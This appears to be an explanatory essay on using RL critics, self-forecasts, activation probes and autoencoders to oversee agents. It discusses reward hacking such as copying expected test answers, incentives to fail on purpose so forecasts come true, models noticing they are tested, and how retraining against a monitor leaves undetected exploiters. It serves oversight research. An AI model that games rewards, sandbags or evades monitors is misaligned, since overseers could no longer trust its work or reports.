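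This dependence on possessions can hide other things the critic has learned. An agent needs a wood pickaxe to collect stone, but the critic typically gives a lower value to a state with stone and a wood pickaxe than to the same state without the pickaxe. This may be correct, because an agent without a pickaxe has usually not yet earned the reward for making one and so has more reward ahead. An expert who understands the game's rules can therefore still be wrong about which state should have the higher value.

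Naderi and colleagues never compared the critic's values with returns. Every test depends only on the order of the values, so a critic that doubled all its outputs would get the same scores. The recorded games contain the rewards that followed every state, so a reliability diagram would have taken little extra work.

### Negative values before the lava

Of the 10,000 games, 69.0% ended in lava. The share was 78.0% when the agent had collected a diamond and 64.2% when it hadn't. In the states immediately before the agent entered lava:

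- 71.8% had a negative predicted value.
- 99.2% had food, water or energy at two or below.
- 57.2% had full health.

The rewards explain why lava could be the better choice. Once the agent has every achievement, it can earn more only by regaining health, and at full health it must lose some first. With a discount of 0.99 per step, losing a health point now and regaining it 20 steps later is worth

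−0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ −0.018

An agent that dies of thirst from full health loses nine health points, a penalty of 0.9 before discounting. Entering lava carries no penalty, because the game ends without deducting the remaining health. Lava is therefore the better choice whenever the expected return from the rest of the game is negative.

Because of discounting, this reasoning also applies to games in which a diamond is still available. A diamond 200 steps away adds only 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13 to the value, even if the agent is certain to get it. Losing two health points in the next few steps would outweigh it.

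Naderi and colleagues then trained a second agent with a penalty of 2 for any death, including death by lava. Delaying death by 100 steps reduces the present value of this penalty from 2 to 2 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.73, so the agent benefits from staying alive. The new agent stopped ending its games in lava, and it did much better at collecting diamonds and eating plants, the two hardest achievements.

The paper calls states with negative values "depressed" and compares the agent to people who have lost meaning in life. The experiment provides no evidence for this comparison, since the discounted rewards are enough to explain the behaviour.

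### Accident or incentive

The lava deaths could also be accidents. Crafter places lava in the same mountains as diamonds, so an agent searching for diamonds often walks near it. If little reward remains, the agent loses almost nothing by dying, and training gives it little reason to be careful. A penalty for dying would fix carelessness too, so the second agent's behaviour doesn't show which explanation is right. The experiment also had only one training run with the penalty and one without.

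The low food, water and energy levels are better evidence. If the deaths were accidents, well-supplied agents should also have walked into lava, but they almost never did. The strength of this evidence depends on how often one of the three levels was that low across all steps near lava, which Naderi and colleagues don't report. If it was a third of those steps, accidents could hardly explain why a level was low in 99.2% of the deaths. But the 99.2% would mean little if the agents were nearly always short of something when they were near lava.

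The negative values need a similar comparison with other late states, and how many there are also depends on small constant shifts in the critic's output. Most values are close to zero late in a game, so subtracting 0.05 from every output could turn many small positive values negative without changing the result of any order test. The 71.8% figure also counts a value of −0.001 the same as one of −0.5.

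The negative values at the last step before lava were lower than the actual returns in these games, which were all exactly zero because no reward followed. This doesn't establish miscalibration, because the states were selected by what happened next. From similar states, the agent may sometimes have turned away from the lava and lost health, in which case a negative average would be correct.

An error in the critic's zero point could even have caused the agent to step into lava. When a game ends without a reward, PPO gives the last action an advantage of 0 − V, where V is the critic's estimate just before that action. If V is −0.2, stepping into lava gets an advantage of +0.2, and training makes that step more likely, whether the −0.2 is an accurate forecast or an error. The critic was also trained with λ = 0.8, so it learned mostly from its own later estimates rather than from final outcomes.

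A researcher could settle this with rollouts by restoring the states just before the lava deaths, replacing the lava with stone, and letting the agent play on many times from each. If the average return is negative, the agent avoided a real loss by entering the lava. If it is positive, the critic undervalued these states, and training on its errors may have taught the agent to give up reward.

An overseer could have discovered the lava deaths by counting them. The critic's values added a possible reason for the deaths, which pointed to a flaw in the reward. These values could also provide a warning before the behaviour appears. If an agent can end an episode without a penalty and its critic gives negative values to many states, training may teach the agent to end the episode.

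### When the policy and the critic disagree

In AlphaGo, KataGo and Leela Chess Zero, the search uses the value estimates to choose a move, and DQN picks the action with the highest value. A PPO critic affects the policy only during training, so deleting it afterwards would not change how the agent acts. A reading of the critic is therefore indirect evidence about what the agent will do.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) compared a PPO policy with its critic in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs through a level past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still ran competently to the end and usually ignored the coin.

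Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin, the critic's value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The coin made no discernible difference. The critic could have been well calibrated in training, where reaching the wall at the end of a level always meant reaching the coin. When the coin is moved, the critic still predicts a large reward at the wall, though there is none there.

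Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest value to positions just before the wall, so a policy that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back. The agent ran through the wall in all 114 cases. They conclude that the policy had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall.

This disagreement arose in a situation that was absent from training. The training level ended at the coin, so neither network had learned what to do or predict beyond the wall. The result doesn't show that policy and critic diverge in familiar states. But an overseer most needs to read the critic in unfamiliar states, and here the position it valued most highly was a poor guide to where the agent went.

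Someone who removed the coin from training images and saw no change in the critic's value estimate could still have suspected the flaw before moving any coins in the game. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the CoinRun result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

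The Crafter tests measured only the critic. A fuller audit would make the same changes to each state and also record the policy's action probabilities. For example, if removing the iron pickaxe lowers the value of a diamond, the agent should also become less likely to try to mine it.

### A value of 0.95 where the overseer expects failure

Suppose a coding agent earns a reward of 1 if its program passes a set of automated tests and 0 otherwise. Its critic gives a value of 0.95, but the overseer thinks the agent is stuck. The critic may have detected a way to solve the problem that the overseer missed. The critic may also be wrong, as KataGo's value head was when it estimated a 99% chance of winning just one move before defeat. Or the agent may be able to pass the tests without solving the problem, perhaps by copying the expected answers.

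The value is the same in all three cases because a critic predicts only the reward. To tell them apart, the overseer can run the agent to the end many times from a saved state and check both whether it got the reward and whether it did the job. The second check must use something that the reward doesn't, such as new tests or a programmer's inspection.

| Reward | Job done | Likely reason for the high value |
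|---|---|---|
| Usually | Usually | The overseer missed a route to success |
| Rarely | Rarely | The critic is wrong |
| Usually | Rarely | The agent can get the reward in an unintended way |

Twenty restarts are enough to detect a large error. If the true chance of reward is 95%, the agent has a 98% chance of getting the reward in at least 17 of them. If the true chance is 50%, the probability of 17 or more is about one in 750. But the overseer has to copy the environment as well as the agent, which is easy when the agent is working on a programming task and difficult when it is sending emails to real people.

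When restarts are impractical, the Crafter method offers an easier first check. The overseer can edit the state to remove a suspected shortcut, such as access to the file of expected answers, and read the critic's estimate again. A fall from 0.95 to 0.1 would strongly suggest that the estimate depended on the shortcut. An unchanged estimate would prove little, since the CoinRun critic didn't respond when the coin was removed either.

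The third explanation, reward hacking, is common in current language-model agents. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports it in 50% to 96% of runs across three leading open models and three benchmarks. Its definition is broad and includes reproducing a memorised solution when the instructions ask the model to solve the problem itself. A critic trained on rewards earned this way should learn to give such runs high values, and it would be well calibrated if it did. An overseer who reads a high value as a sign that all is well would then be reassured when the agent is reward hacking.

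Goodfire also found a direction in the models' activations that accompanies reward hacking, and trained probes to detect it. The probes caught cases that another language model had missed when reading the agent's written reasoning. A probe like this, combined with a critic, could help distinguish an unintended success from an intended one without restarting the agent.

### Training against the reading

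The most direct way for an overseer to train away a worrying value is to train the critic to output lower values whenever the agent is about to exploit a flaw. This leaves the flaw in place, and the critic's output no longer predicts reward.

Another method is to penalise the policy when the critic assigns a high value to something the overseer disapproves of. The agent can avoid this penalty by giving up the exploit, or by reaching the same reward through states that the critic undervalues. The second option exploits the critic's errors, much as the search for better robot bodies in *Shape Your Body* exploited a critic's overestimates.

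Even a reading that is never used in the training loss can become misleading if developers keep retraining until it raises no alarm. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 training runs produce an agent that exploits the reward, and the reading detects 90% of these agents and never raises a false alarm. Then 145 agents pass, and 95 of them, or 66%, exploit the reward. The reading is as accurate as before, but the developers have discarded every agent it detected, so any exploiting agents that remain are ones it missed.

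The safer response is to correct the reward. Naderi and colleagues changed the penalty for dying and trained a new agent. Nothing pushed the new critic's output in a particular direction, so it could learn the new returns without distortion. However, the developers have to know what is wrong with the reward to correct it, and they still need a separate check that the correction worked.

### Asking a language model for its chances

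Many developers train language models without a critic, and a model doesn't need one after training. An overseer can instead ask the model how likely it is to succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a version of this in which the agent writes a number from 0 to 100 with every action. The number is meant to estimate the chance that the whole task will end in success, given everything so far, so it is a stated value estimate with a reward of 1 for success and no discounting. It doesn't measure whether the current step is correct, because a long task can have several good next steps.

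Models asked for such forecasts are usually too optimistic. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chances of solving short tasks before attempting them, with any hidden reasoning turned off so that they couldn't solve the task first. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

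Agents on longer tasks show the same optimism. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents for forecasts before, during and after the work. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success and succeeded 22% of the time. The average squared error can't be smaller than the square of the average error, so these forecasts had a Brier score of at least 0.55² ≈ 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always predicting 50%.

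Forecasts made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made after it, though the difference wasn't always significant. This is surprising, because the reviewer had more information. Models may rate finished work as correct even when it isn't. Kaddour and colleagues got the best calibration by asking the reviewer to look for bugs.

The size of the error varies widely between models. *Blind Spots* (2026) collected models' forecasts of success on computer tasks, made from the task description alone. The average forecast was too high by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of tasks, all three models' forecasts fell, but their success rates fell further, so the gaps grew by two or three points. Subtracting a fixed amount for each model would therefore remove most of the average error on both sets, but it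 wouldn't help identify which tasks will fail.

Asking models broad questions about their ability is less useful. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own skill at a type of prediction were a comparatively unreliable guide to how well they did. Their probabilities for individual cases were typically poorly calibrated too, but in many tasks the more extreme ones were more often right, so a user could act on those and ignore the rest.

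Training a model to forecast better has a risk that a separate critic doesn't. The model controls both the forecast and the outcome, so it can make a forecast come true by failing. Suppose the reward is 1 for success, minus w times the squared error of the forecast. With a true chance of success p, an honest attempt earns an average of

p − w × p(1 − p)

A model that forecasts 0% and fails on purpose scores 0. With w = 1, an honest attempt scores p², so trying is always at least as good. With w = 2, failing on purpose scores higher whenever p is below 0.5. The model would then stop trying to solve hard tasks, and its forecasts on them would be perfectly calibrated.

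### Probes for eventual success

Fitting a probe to the activations of a finished model avoids this problem, because it doesn't change the model's behaviour. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, built two predictors of whether an agent will complete its task. One uses how activations change over the whole interaction, and the other uses activations at the points where the model chooses an action. They tested both on command-line, database and Python tasks with three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Both predicted success better than methods based on the model's text and token probabilities, and neither required extra answers or a change to the prompt.

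Some of this success could come from recognising difficult tasks, as with critics for mathematics. The models are also small by current standards, and the robot probes in the previous section show how much accuracy can fall on new tasks.

Probes have one clear advantage over a critic for oversight, because the overseer chooses what they predict. A critic learns to predict the training reward, including its flaws, while a probe can be trained on a stricter measure, such as whether an expert accepted the work. The overseer could train one probe to predict the reward and another to predict the expert's verdict. If the first gave a 95% chance of reward and the second a 10% chance of acceptance, the agent would probably be about to earn its reward in a way that the expert would reject. Training the second probe would require enough expert verdicts, including some on rewarded work that turned out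 to be bad.

### Turning activations into text

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended tool developed by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. One copy of a language model turns a set of activations into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which suffers if the description leaves out something important.

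In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but hadn't written this down. Such information could help explain a high value, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. But training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so a false statement could survive if the second copy had learned to reconstruct the right activations from it.

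In *Interpretability team priorities update*, an account of the work of Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey (2026) argues that it is becoming more urgent to improve and evaluate monitors that inspect activations directly. Lindsey's reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may reveal less. The example given is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better at this than earlier Claude models. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

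These descriptions are also harder to check than a value estimate. When descriptions say that the model expects its program to pass the tests, an overseer can collect a few hundred of them and count how many of the programs pass. But a statement that the model believes it is being tested has no later result to compare it with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to check their findings in other ways, such as changing the prompt and seeing whether the model's behaviour changed.
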